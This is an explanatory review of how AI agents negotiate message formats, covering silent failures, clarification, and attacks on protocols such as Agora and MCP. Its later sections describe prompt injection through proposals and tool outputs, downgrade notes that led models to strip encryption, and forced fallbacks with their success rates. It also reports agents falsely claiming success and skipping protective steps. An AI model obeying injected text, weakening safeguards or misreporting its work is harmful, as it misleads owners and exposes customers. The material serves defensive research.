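| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Only the new method both completed the safe calls and stopped the unsafe ones. The sample is tiny, but fixed code determines the outcome, so more runs would probably give the same result. The method added about 0.03 milliseconds per call on a single machine and about 10 milliseconds on a replicated cloud set-up. With 32 simultaneous requests, the cloud version handled about 63% as many calls as an unprotected one.

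The method also needs a trusted gateway, a register of every version, and somebody to review the code, which is a harder problem for Alice and Bob. A company can arrange these for its own tools, but Alice has no access to Bob's code and can't verify which version is running. They could still use the basic idea if Bob included a label identifying its routine and data source in every reply, and Alice's routine stopped when the label changed. This would detect the switch to the new supplier if Bob updates the label honestly and knows which changes require a new label.

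The simpler remedy is to state the value explicitly. Both GitHub versions create a private repository when the call includes `private: true`. With almost no overhead, Bob can send `"precipitation": null` for an unknown amount and 0 for a dry day, so that neither agent relies on the meaning of a missing field, which could change. Bob can also add a `unit` field with the value "mm", though this helps only if Alice's routine checks it.

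Explicit values work only if the receiver uses the field. In a case similar to GitHub's, one release of Microsoft's Azure MCP server turns off public network access by default, while the previous release turns it on. The older release doesn't use the new option, so Kim and Kang's program couldn't confirm that a call explicitly turning access off was safe with the older release. An explicit value also doesn't show which version received it. When Kim and Kang instructed models to fill in safe values, nine of 16 completed calls still reached a different version from the one the model had seen.

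### When the interface changes but its meaning does not

In Kim and Kang's examples, the text stays the same and its effect changes. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, studied the reverse, in which a tool works as before but its description changes. They made three kinds of change: outdated examples in the description, renamed or reordered fields, and extra tools that resemble the right one.

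On 300 tasks based on conversations, the accuracy of the small open model Qwen3.5-9B fell by 1.3 percentage points with changed descriptions, 0.7 with changed fields, 4.7 with one extra tool, and 5.0 with all three changes together. The stronger closed model GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points on a different set of 200 tasks, even though the changes there were more aggressive.

Renaming a field in a negotiated format causes only a small loss when a model handles the messages, because the model adapts to the new name. But if Alice uses a routine to handle replies and Bob renames `precipitation`, the routine will get every reply wrong until somebody rewrites it.

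The harm from similar tools probably applies better to protocol documents, because an agent that finds three weather formats in a database has to pick one from their descriptions, much as Qwen3.5-9B had to pick a tool. The study didn't test protocol documents, which are longer and give a model more to compare.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a repair step. A program checks each call against the schema and, if the call is invalid, gives the model a list of the errors and another chance. After the changes, this step raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on the conversations and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the other set. Simply repeating the request raised it by only one or two points. Some of the gain came from tasks that the model had got wrong before anything changed.

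The checking program could detect nearly all of the failures. Of the tasks that the model got right before the changes and wrong afterwards, 20 of 22 in one set and all 45 in the other produced an invalid or incomplete call. This result mostly doesn't carry over to negotiated formats, because the study kept the meaning of every tool fixed. It therefore left out changes such as a new unit or default, which produce valid messages.

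### How quickly do written instructions go out of date?

Many agents keep a library of skills, which are written procedures for tasks such as deploying a web service. A skill depends on outside software, addresses and settings, so it can go out of date when any of them changes. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, examined 49 real skills and found that 22 had at least one outdated assumption.

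The tool SkillGuard uses a model to list a skill's assumptions and separate those the procedure relies on from those it merely mentions. For example, the procedure relies on a version number in an installation command, but not on the same number in a comment. Checks that skipped this step raised false alarms in 40% of cases, while SkillGuard raised none in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed.

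It misses many real changes, though. Given a list of known changes to compare with the skills, it found 76% of them with the best model and 24% with the weakest. When it had to look for changes itself among the 49 real skills, it flagged 12 of the 22 outdated ones. It also flagged two that the team had labelled as current, which a later review found were outdated.

The figure of 22 out of 49 doesn't transfer to protocol documents. The weather document refers to no outside software or addresses, so it has little that could go out of date. The routines are more like skills. Bob's routine assumes a certain database, column names and units, none of which appear in the document. Bob could list these assumptions next to the routine and check them whenever the database changes. Alice can't do this for Bob, and some assumptions are hard to check from outside. SkillGuard relied on public evidence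 such as package registries and web addresses, but a supplier's switch from daily maximums to averages may leave no public trace.

Fan and colleagues also measured what a model needs to know to repair an outdated skill. When they told it only that the skill was stale, it succeeded in 10% of cases. A plain description of the change raised this to 60%, and SkillGuard's record of the failed assumption raised it to 78%, though the difference between the last two isn't statistically significant. The test for success was fairly crude, since it checked only that the new value had replaced the old one in the text, not whether the procedure worked. Changes to login methods were harder, and none of the three repairs succeeded.

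This finding should apply to routines too, because a model that rewrites one also needs information about what changed. Agora's "rejected" reply gives Alice even less information than "the skill is stale". To repair its routine, Alice would need a plain-language message from Bob explaining that precipitation is now in centimetres, and Bob can send one only if it has detected the change.

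## Do agents notice a misunderstanding, and does returning to natural language repair it?

Agora's main safeguard is to return to plain language when a routine fails. This is cheap, at about two cents per exchange in the weather example, but it works only if an agent can tell that the routine has failed. Loud failures, such as a crash, a timeout or a rejected message, give a program a signal it can act on, but silent failures don't, because the exchange reports success.

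### Which failures start the fallback?

Marro and colleagues let each agent decide when to use a routine and when to use its model, and their specification has no rule for switching between them. The natural triggers are an error in the agent's own code and the `status` field of the reply. With those two triggers, Alice would react as follows:

| Event | Status of Bob's reply | Does Alice return to plain language? |
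|---|---|---|
| Bob no longer supports the format | "rejected" | Yes |
| Bob's model fails to start | "failure" | Yes |
| Bob's routine writes malformed JSON | "success" | Yes, because Alice's parser stops with an error |
| Bob doesn't know the place, and the document defines an `error` field | "success" | Only if Alice's routine checks that field |
| Bob has no rain figure, and Alice's routine fills in 0 | "success" | No |
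| Bob sends centimetres instead of millimetres | "success" | No |

The unknown place counts as a success because Bob did what the document required. So the more errors a document covers, the fewer of them appear in the status field.

The last two events leave Alice's code with a plausible number of the right type, so nothing triggers the fallback and Alice's model never reads the reply. (A hostile counterpart has the opposite interest and may cause a loud failure on purpose, to get its text in front of Alice's model.)

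The 100-agent demonstration doesn't show how well the fallback works. Marro and colleagues report what plain-language messages cost, but not how many of them followed a failed routine or whether they solved the problem.

*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test suite of 12 other multi-agent systems and classifies their failures. About 75% were silent failures, in which the answer looked plausible but was unusable. Missing or vague content made up 48% of all failures and wrong facts 28%, while crashes made up 6% and timeouts 2%. These systems ran mostly on small models and answered largely in free text. Missing content should be easier to catch in a negotiated format, because a routine can check whether a field is there, but wrong facts are no easier to catch.

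Asking the other agent whether everything worked may not help either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of success with the state of the systems they were operating. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps, agents designed to declare explicitly that they had finished reported success in 75.8% of their failures. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models.

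### Do agents notice a misunderstanding when they talk?

If Alice does return to plain language, she and Bob have to work out what they understood differently. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested this ability with a negotiation game. The agents talked in plain language, as Alice and Bob would after a failure, but they used no negotiated formats or routines, so the evidence is indirect.

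Two agents share a supply of, for example, 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each has a budget of $18 and three private projects, such as one that turns two units of stone into 6 points. In each of the game's four rounds, the agents send each other up to five messages and then submit their purchases simultaneously. If together they ask for more of a resource than there is (an "overdraw"), both get nothing.

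Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games, against themselves and each other. The games used only scenarios that every model had solved alone when given all the information, so bad results should come from the interaction, not the arithmetic.

The pairs overdrew in 15.7% of the 2,880 rounds. Two other models read the transcripts and labelled what happened in each round. A round could have several labels:

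| Label | All rounds | Rounds with the best joint result | Overdrawn rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned mental models: incompatible beliefs about the task, left unresolved | 21.4% | 17.1% | 38.8% |
| Agreement abandonment: an agent breaks a public commitment without warning | 17.1% | 7.4% | 41.7% |
| Coordination withdrawal: an agent settles for less to avoid a conflict | 32.6% | 11.9% | 32.8% |
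| Misalignment recovery: an agent spots a problem and the pair improves its shared understanding | 23.8% | 29.5% | 0.9% |

The labelling model labelled 685 rounds as recovery and 616 as unresolved misunderstanding, which would mean the agents repaired roughly half of their misunderstandings. The real share is probably lower, because in a sample of 40 rounds, people found recovery in 15% and the model labelled 40% as recovery. The two agreed only weakly on which rounds qualified.

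Agents can also get a good result without understanding each other. In 17.1% of the rounds with the best possible joint result, they had incompatible beliefs about the task. Alice and Bob could similarly exchange useful forecasts for months while disagreeing about what `temperature` means.

In one game, the first agent stated that `project_c` required two units of stone. The second replied that `project_c` needed five units of gold and no stone. Both were right, because each had its own private project with that name. Although their instructions explained that the other party's projects were different, each agent treated its own list as the rules for both, and they had not resolved the disagreement when the round ended. In another game, an agent noticed that its partner's projects didn't match its own "rule sheet" and asked which rules the partner was using. These agents noticed that something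 was wrong, but they looked for a factual mistake when the problem was that one name had two meanings.

One successful repair was more concrete. An agent proposed a split based on a misunderstanding of its partner's project. The partner replied with the exact quantities the project needed and a new split that met those needs. The first agent accepted, and the two agents achieved the best joint result.

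Pairs were much less likely to repeat their purchases when the game announced a failure. It announced every overdraw to both agents, and when the projects stayed the same, pairs repeated the failed purchases in only 0.6% of cases. After a round that went through but fell short of the best joint result, they repeated their purchases in 29.2% of cases. This rose to 46.0% when the agents' goals were fully compatible, the condition closest to Alice and Bob's. Cooperative agents that get an acceptable result have little reason to check whether a better one was possible.

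### What helped the agents in the game?

Talking helped a great deal. When goals conflicted most, pairs earned 63.2% of the best possible joint reward with conversation and 18.0% without it.

A shared written reference helped with misunderstandings in particular. When Yao and colleagues put both agents' project lists into both prompts in games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, unresolved misunderstandings fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%. Protocol documents may also help, since they give both agents the same text. But the project lists contained every relevant requirement, while the weather document leaves out what its temperature refers to.

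With the lists, agents abandoned agreements almost as often as without them (13.8% of rounds, down from 14.8%), and the share of rounds with the best joint result didn't improve. Agents may have broken some agreements out of self-interest, since each was trying to maximise its own reward, a conflict that Alice and Bob don't have.

The team also tried two short instructions in a smaller test with Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5. Telling agents to begin by sharing their project details cut overdraws from 28.7% to 17.5%, but telling them to reason about the other party's goals lowered the share of best results from 20.7% to 16.3%. So when Alice returns to plain language, it should probably start by stating its own definitions ("I read `temperature` as the daily maximum in Celsius") instead of speculating about Bob's.

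### What does it cost to build in a way of asking?

Agents can always ask a question in plain language, but few protocols define how. Yuan and colleagues surveyed 18 protocols and gave only A2A, Agora and PXP full credit for supporting clarification. In A2A, for instance, an agent that receives an ambiguous request can ask a question before it acts.

Agora's specification defines only a status and a free-form body, not the structured error reply with retry advice that the survey describes. Its basic transaction is a single request followed by a single reply, and the wrapper has no field that links a question to the exchange it concerns. Marro and colleagues had to add a simple protocol for multi-round conversations for their demonstration, and they left open whether it should become part of the standard.

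Older standards dealt with some of this. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) was an association of companies and universities that standardised how software agents interact. In its protocols (FIPA, 2002), all messages in an exchange carry the same conversation identifier. An agent that agrees to do something and then can't sends a "failure" message, and the receiver of any message can reply "not-understood".

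A "not-understood" reply may end the exchange and cancel any commitments the agents made during it. If a restaurant agent has already reserved a driver, for example, it could lose the reservation over a "not-understood" about the delivery address. The reply also doesn't help with silent failures, because an agent that reads minutes as seconds has no reason to send it.

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* proposes checking each request against a schema before asking anything. One model call marks every required field as settled, ambiguous or missing, and the agent then asks only about fields that aren't settled. For "a flight from LAX to New York next Tuesday", it would ask which New York airport the customer wants. The paper compares this with guessing and with letting the model decide whether to ask. These are the results for Claude Sonnet:

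| Method | Ambiguous questions answered correctly | Model calls | Incomplete flight bookings completed correctly | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 35% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Model decides whether to ask | 44% | 1.10 | 67% | 2.93 |
| Check against a schema first | 52% | 2.00 | 72% | 1.00 |

The 1.10 calls mean that when the model could choose whether to ask, it did so for at most one ambiguous question in ten, although every question had several valid readings. In the flight bookings, where the customer hadn't named an airline, it nearly always asked. Models seem to notice missing information much more readily than a second meaning.

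A further test supports this. Removing the list of possible meanings lowered the schema method's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 51% to 35% but didn't change its accuracy on flight bookings. This suggests that, with the weather format, a model would notice a missing rain figure by itself but would need the document to state that "temperature for that day" can mean a maximum or an average.

The table understates the costs of real use. The answers to the agent's questions came straight from the dataset, so they were always right and needed no model call. Answers from Bob would take at least one more call and might be wrong.

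Training may be one reason models guess. Yu, Chen and Li (2026), in *Distributed Agent System*, argue that developers often penalise a missing answer as heavily as a wrong one, so models don't learn when to refuse or ask. They present no experiment, but failure to ask is familiar enough that MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures, has a separate label for it.

Another option is to have a separate model watch the messages. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, trained a small model to read each message between agents and decide whether to ask the sender or receiver a question. Adding this model raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points in four multi-agent systems. On one set of maths problems, it increased running time by about 8% and cost by 5%, while GPT-5 in the same role increased them by 29% and 34%.

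After one question, the small model judged a second unnecessary in 82.5% of cases where information was missing, but in only 58.3% of cases where agents used a name inconsistently, which was also the problem with `project_c`. These figures don't measure whether the answers were correct.

Those overheads apply to systems where a model already handles every message. Alice and Bob's routines save money by not calling a model, and having one read every forecast would cancel much of that saving.

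### How does one wrong value travel down a chain?

Misunderstandings are harder to find when several agents depend on each other, as the restaurant, delivery and traffic agents do in the 100-agent demonstration. Marro and colleagues observed this chain working. The error below is hypothetical but follows from the design.

Suppose the traffic and delivery agents negotiate a format with a numeric field `delay` without specifying its unit. The traffic agent's routine sends minutes, and the delivery agent's routine reads seconds. When the roads are jammed, the traffic agent sends 25. The delivery agent adds 25 seconds to a 15-minute trip and reports a delivery time of about 15 minutes instead of 40. The restaurant agent passes this on to the customer's assistant, and all three replies have the status "success".

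After the first exchange, the mistake is hard to notice because the restaurant agent receives an ordinary delivery time, with no delay or unit that it could question. If the assistant asks in plain language whether the time is right, the restaurant's model can only repeat what the delivery agent told it, or ask again and get the same answer. The agents in the demonstration knew only their immediate contacts, so the assistant couldn't ask the traffic agent. The first sign of the mistake would be a late dinner, which the customer would probably attribute to traffic.

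Researchers have observed errors spreading in this way in other systems. Lin and colleagues had annotators examine the messages between agents in 824 logs. Of the errors they classified, 36.8% were corrupted values or structures, 29.1% were missing details such as units or conditions, and 27.3% were names whose meaning changed along the way. Later agents often built on these errors instead of correcting them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs of agent systems on security-related tasks, and traced how omitting a security measure at one stage affected later stages. Models handled the intermediate messages in these systems and might have noticed the errors, whereas a chain of routines can notice an error only if someone has programmed a check.

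### How can shared documents spread a faulty format?

A chain passes on a wrong value, and a shared database can also spread the format document that caused it. In the demonstration, an assistant that had negotiated a format sent the document to one of the shared databases. Other assistants had to look for an existing document before they could negotiate a new one, which favored existing documents.

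Marro and colleagues observed documents spreading and agents settling on common formats. They don't report a faulty format spreading, but the design they describe wouldn't prevent it. The assistant submits the document when the negotiation ends, before anyone has relied on it, and the paper describes no way to record problems that appear later.

Suppose a second delivery company's agent finds the document with the `delay` field. One of the original agents may have mentioned minutes during the negotiation, but the new agent has no transcript of it. Its model also has to guess the unit, and might choose minutes or seconds. If most adopters choose minutes, the document will seem reliable, and the few that choose seconds will have trouble finding out why their estimates are wrong.

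Coding errors spread less easily because each adopter writes its own routine, though similar models may repeat the same mistake. Gaps and forks reach every adopter because the hash guarantees that everyone gets the same text.

Repairs don't spread as easily. If the first delivery agent finds the error and resolves it with the traffic agent in natural language, only those two have the correction. They still have to correct the routine, or the next message will contain the same error.

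### Which checks can agents run while using a format?

Silent failures produce no signal, so agents need checks to detect them. Schema validation takes the least compute because it needs no model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists it among the controls for communication failures, with agents passing on their results in a schema fixed in advance so that software can check them for completeness. In the weather format, validation would catch a missing rain figure, a number sent as text or the unlisted condition "sleet", but not a wrong unit. It turns the errors it catches into loud failures that start the fallback.

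Range checks test the values themselves. Alice could reject London temperatures below −20°C or above 45°C. If Bob's routine switched to Fahrenheit, a mild 11°C day would arrive as 52, and Alice would reject it. But a freezing day would arrive as 32 and pass as a hot one. Alice can also compare fields, since "rainy" with 0 mm of rain is suspicious. Another check is to compare periods. If average rainfall drops to a tenth of last month's, Bob may have started sending centimetres, or the month may have been dry. A false alarm costs only about two cents if Alice settles it with one plain-language question, so the limits can be fairly tight.

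The most thorough check is to compare some of the routine's answers with a model's. If Alice's model rereads Bob's reply, it can catch errors in Alice's routine, such as treating a missing rain figure as a dry day, but not errors in Bob's routine, because it reads the same wrong number. To catch those, Alice has to repeat the request in plain language, so that Bob's model looks up the forecast and writes out the units. If Bob's routine reported 1.2 and Bob's model answers "12 mm", one of them is wrong. The comparison misses an error if Bob's model makes the same mistake as the routine, and it can raise a false alarm if the forecast changes between the two requests.

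Alice can't do this for every message without losing the savings from the format. If it picks messages at random and checks a share *s* of them, it will receive 1/*s* faulty messages on average by the time it checks one, however rare the fault is. At $0.020 per check, the trade-off looks like this:

| Share of messages checked | Added cost per message | Average number of faulty messages up to the first one checked |
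|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.0002 | 100 |
| 5% | $0.001 | 20 |
| 20% | $0.004 | 5 |

This assumes the check detects every fault, so the real numbers of faulty messages would be higher. If another model is the judge, it adds its own errors. Ma and colleagues found that judges disagreed about what kind of failure had occurred, and that a judge reading only the log could pass a run that never finished, because the right answer appeared somewhere in the log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also found model judges unreliable at spotting false claims of success, while simple statistical classifiers did well on the benchmark they were trained for. For forecasts, Alice can avoid a judge by having its model extract the three values from Bob's plain-language answer and comparing them in code.

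Random checks also cover all messages equally, although a wrong forecast for a sunny day rarely matters to the tour company. Alice would do better to focus on replies where an error would matter more. For example, it could check every "rainy" forecast for which its routine is not going to send a warning.

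## How can a proposed message format carry an attack?

A hostile counterpart can use a format negotiation to make Alice do something its owner wouldn't allow. Agora gives the counterpart a good opportunity to do this, because Alice has to read a stranger's text closely and then act on it.

The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which a language model treats text from an outside party as an instruction. The usual advice is to have the model treat outside text purely as data. An agent that summarises a web page can do this, since nothing on the page should change what the agent does next. Alice can't do it fully, because a protocol document consists largely of instructions, and some of them, such as "Send the date as YYYY-MM-DD", should change Alice's behaviour. Its model therefore has to follow some of the stranger's instructions and ignore others in the same document.

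A proposal can also do harm without any injected instruction. Suppose a forecasting agent asks Alice to include the customer's name and phone number in every request, so that it can match forecasts to bookings. The format is valid and both routines would work, but Alice would disclose its customers' data with every message. A filter for prompt injection would probably not flag the proposal.

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, note that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and has no explicit threat model (an account of what an attacker might try).

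### Where does the stranger's text come in?

The first route for an attack is the negotiation messages. Alice's model reads each proposal in full, and if the same model manages the bookings, an instruction injected into a proposal could reach the booking system too. Alice also reveals information when it explains what it needs, which Anbiaee and colleagues list among Agora's risks.

A stranger can also attack through the protocol document, without any negotiation. It can send Bob a request containing an unfamiliar document hash and the address of a copy, and Bob then downloads the document, as Marro and colleagues specify. The stranger supplied both the hash and the text, so a match between them doesn't show that the text is safe. The download is also risky because Bob's software connects to an address the stranger chose, which could be a machine on Bob's internal network.

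A document can also refer to other documents by their hashes. Alice might approve a harmless document that takes half its rules from a second document, which may refer to a third. The specification doesn't limit the length of this chain. But the hashes prevent anyone from replacing a referenced document without being detected, so Alice only has to review the whole chain once.

Later messages can carry text too, since the weather format accepts any string as the location. If Bob's model handles the requests, it reads every location a stranger sends, whereas a routine looks the string up in a database without a model reading it. This protection lasts only while the routine works, and text can still pass through a routine and reach a model later. For example, Alice's routine might copy an error message into a log that her model reads when something goes wrong.

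Through a shared database, an attacker can reach agents it has never contacted. These agents may choose a document by its name and description, which the attacker wrote. Anbiaee and colleagues tested a similar choice with MCP, using two servers, one of them hostile, that offered a payment tool under the same name. When the hostile server's description contained extra signs of trustworthiness, a simple scoring program sent it all 100 payments. When the two descriptions were identical and the program broke ties at random, it sent the hostile server 52 of 100. These results follow almost directly from the selection rules. A language model might choose more carefully, but it would have to rely on the same two descriptions.

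### How often does injected text work?

No one seems to have tested prompt injection on negotiated documents. The closest measurements are of attacks on agents that use tools. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) ran 847 attack scenarios on agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and compared agents that reached their tools through MCP with agents that called equivalent tools directly. They also tested AttestMCP, their extension of MCP, which adds signed certificates, authenticated messages and a rule that the user must approve any flow of data between servers.

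| Attack | Success with direct calls | With MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompts written by a server | not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All attacks | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The attack in the fourth row uses an MCP feature that lets a server ask the agent's model to respond to a prompt. A hostile server can label its prompt as coming from the user. This worked in 58.3% of attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% on GPT-4o and 72.1% on Llama. Agora has no such feature, but its negotiations also pass a stranger's text directly to a model.

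Attacks from a hostile server succeeded in 47.8% of cases when it was the only server and in 78.3% when it was one of five, because the model kept the output of all the servers in one context. Alice would have a similar problem if it negotiated with several counterparts in one long conversation, since a hostile forecasting agent's proposal could then affect how Alice deals with a taxi company.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well resist these attacks better. The percentages also depend on the choice of scenarios, so they don't predict how often an attack on a protocol document would succeed.

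### Arguing for a weaker format

In a downgrade attack, a counterpart persuades an agent to accept a format less secure than others they both support. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, describe this risk for ANP and similar protocols. A hostile agent claims a compatibility problem and asks to switch from, say, structured JSON to free text. The paper reports no experiment, but the attack follows from the purpose of negotiation, which is partly to let agents accommodate each other's limitations.

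In the weather format, the counterpart might say that its software can't handle a fixed list of conditions and ask for `weatherCondition` to accept any string. The field could then carry injected text. An honest agent whose database includes "sleet" and "fog" could send an identical request, so Alice can't identify an attack from the wording alone.

The closest experiment to a downgrade attack on a format is in *Nothing Breaks*, where Han (2026) had agents edit the configuration of a server that used post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Han also gave some agents a short note in which this encryption was blamed for connection failures with older clients and a conventional setting was recommended for now. The note contained no instruction to ignore rules and would have looked normal in an engineering ticket. Han then used a program to check whether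 the edited configuration was valid and still offered the stronger encryption.

| Model and condition | Runs that removed the stronger encryption |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, note in a document | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1, neutral document instead | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1, note in a tool description | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1, note in a document, with a prompt-injection detector | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1, note in a document, with a prompt that rules out the change | 0 of 40 |
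| Gemini 2.5 Pro, note in a document, with the detector | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, note in a document | 0 of 30 |

GPT-5.1 refused all 20 times when the request was openly an attack. It apparently recognised text that looked like an attack but missed a harmful change that came with a sensible reason. In runs without an attacker, it removed the encryption in only 5 of 180 cases, so the note caused nearly all the removals in the runs that included it. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted this note, but in a second test it removed the signature checks on software releases in all 20 runs.

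The weakened servers started normally and clients could still connect. A looser message format would also keep working, and its routines would report success. A keyword search of 150 of the agents' reports found none that mentioned the security consequence, though Han warns that the search could have missed other wordings.

The result should partly carry over to negotiated formats, because Alice also takes technical advice from a document. But it may overstate the danger, because Han's agents found the note among their own project files or tool descriptions, while Alice knows that a proposal comes from another party. A model might be more sceptical of advice from such a source, but nobody seems to have tested that.

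### Forcing a return to plain language

A counterpart can also make Alice abandon a structured format without arguing against it, by replying "rejected" to every request or sending malformed JSON until Alice falls back on plain language. Alice's model then reads text that the routine would have kept from it, and any checks built into the routine no longer run. Each exchange also goes back to costing Alice about two cents, so a counterpart that keeps doing this can run up Alice's bill.

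Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, measured how agents behave after failures that an attacker could cause. Their agents edited files, uploaded them or queried databases, and each task required a protective step first, such as making a backup or scanning for confidential data. The team made the protective service fail temporarily without changing any instructions. Agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally. When faults occurred at random instead, this happened in 9 of 247 such runs, partly because fewer agents encountered a fault. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so its user would have seen an ordinary success.

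The seven models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped it from the start in 25 of 36. Agents also acted without the required protection in about a third of runs without faults, so the faults made an existing weakness worse, at least for some models.

The study has no direct equivalent of a negotiated format, but its remedy would suit Alice. Ma and colleagues moved the protection requirements out of the agent's plan and into a program that checks every sensitive action, however the agent reached it. In a further experiment, there were 97 losses of protection in runs without this program and none in the 576 runs scheduled with it. Alice could apply its range checks to every forecast, including those its model extracts from a plain-language reply.

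### How does the 2026 threat model rate Agora and ANP?

Anbiaee and colleagues compared MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP using a risk-assessment method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They defined twelve weaknesses, four each for setting up, operating and updating an agent. One is the lack of protection against returning to an old version. For each protocol, they rated each weakness's likelihood and impact as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) and multiplied the two numbers. A product of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high.

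Their overall assessments for the two protocols with negotiated formats were:

| Stage | Agora | ANP |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Mostly high: agents declare their own identities, and proof is optional | Low to medium: cryptography ties each agent to its identity |
| Operating | High: agents negotiate documents whose origin nobody has to prove | Mixed: strong authentication, but a breach could spread between layers |
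| Updating | High: old or fake documents can spread through the network | Lower than the other three, though updates may be out of step across organisations |

These ratings are qualitative judgements. Anbiaee and colleagues had no incident data and did not attack either protocol. They say they based the ratings on specifications and documented design decisions, but *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes the comparison as based on literature review instead of direct analysis of the specifications.

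Some of the reasons for Agora's ratings are debatable. One is that agents' negotiation data can change without detection, but HTTPS protects the messages in transit, and the hash check exposes an altered document unless the attacker has prepared two texts with the same hash. The high ratings do seem justified on authorship, because Agora has no way to prove who wrote a document.

ANP's better ratings come mainly from its identity system, which makes it harder to impersonate a weather service but wouldn't stop a correctly identified one from asking for customers' phone numbers. The ratings are also for a design that leaves much open. *AgentRFC* (2026), which expands ANP as "Agent Negotiation Protocol", uses it as a baseline for a maximally underspecified protocol. The comparison is more useful as a checklist of weaknesses than as a measure of the protocols' relative safety.

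### Can two documents have the same hash?

Two different texts with the same hash are called a collision. Agora's 2024 specification uses the hash algorithm SHA-1. Researchers have known how to produce SHA-1 collisions since 2017, when Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues published two different PDF files with the same hash in *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), Leurent and Peyrin showed that an attacker can choose two texts and calculate additions that make their hashes match, for about $45,000 in rented computing power.

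A hostile agent could prepare two weather documents in this way, one giving precipitation in millimetres and the other in centimetres. It could negotiate the first with Alice and give the second to Bob. Both copies would pass the hash check, and each agent would conclude that the other had the same text.

The attacker has to create both documents together. Nobody has published a practical way to find a second text with the same hash as somebody else's existing document, so Alice and Bob's original format is safe from this attack. Alice can also make a prepared pair useless by adding a random string to the beginning of the draft before accepting it. The calculated additions are blocks of random-looking bytes, which would stand out in a plain-text document, so rejecting documents with unprintable characters should also make the attack harder.

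An attacker that only wants Alice to accept a harmful format can propose it openly, without a hash collision. Collisions matter more when someone approves or signs a document by its hash, because the approval would then cover both documents with that hash.

It is unclear whether Agora still uses SHA-1. Yuan and colleagues refer only to a "content hash" in their 2026 description, and the PyPI page for Agora's library doesn't name a hash function. Switching to SHA-256, which has no known collisions, would be a simple change to the specification, but existing documents would need new identifiers.

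### How can an agent read proposals more safely?

Alice can give proposals to a separate model that has no tools and no access to bookings or other conversations. An injected instruction to forward customer data would have no effect, because that model can't send anything. In Han's experiment, a proxy designed to separate instructions from retrieved data prevented the downgrade in all 40 runs, while the detector prevented none. This separation works only if the attacker's text arrives as data, and Han points out that tool descriptions don't. A model without tools can still give bad advice, and the attack succeeds if it recommends the looser format and Alice accepts.

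Alice can limit what passes from the reading model to the rest of the system by accepting only typed fields. For each field in the proposed format, the reading model would fill in a record such as this:

```
{
  "field": "precipitation",
  "type": "number",
  "unit": "mm",
  "if_missing": "unknown"
}
```

Ordinary code would check that each record's type, unit and rule for missing values come from fixed lists, and that its field name is a short string of letters. The model that writes the routine would see only these records, not the stranger's prose. The checks would not establish whether the model's code is safe to run. A record can express only what its designers anticipated. If it has no entry for whether a temperature is a maximum or an average, that information is lost even when the original document stated it. The checks would also accept a field called `customerPhone`, so they would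 not stop a format from including a field for personal data.

To block that field, Alice needs a minimum standard that negotiation can't lower. Alice's owner could specify that weather requests contain only a date and a place, that conditions come from a fixed list, and that every number has a unit. Wibowo and Polyzos say that ways to enforce such minimums during autonomous negotiation are unexplored.

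Code should enforce the minimum, because a prompt is less reliable. When Maloyan and Namiot told agents never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, the success rate of attacks that spread between servers fell only from 61.3% to 47.2%. In Han's study, a prompt prevented the encryption downgrade in all 200 runs across five attack strategies, but in 23 of 40 runs agents made a different harmful change that the prompt didn't mention. Code can also miss cases, so listing the permitted fields is safer than listing the forbidden ones.

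A strict minimum also turns away honest counterparts that can't meet it. When Ma and colleagues simply blocked unsafe actions after a failure, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. With guidance on safe alternatives, it completed 21 of 33. Alice could likewise tell a counterpart which formats it would accept, instead of just refusing.

As another protection against downgrades, an AttestMCP client expects valid credentials every time from a server that has presented them before, and warns the user if they are missing. Alice could similarly record the strictest format it has used with each counterpart, although this wouldn't help at first contact.

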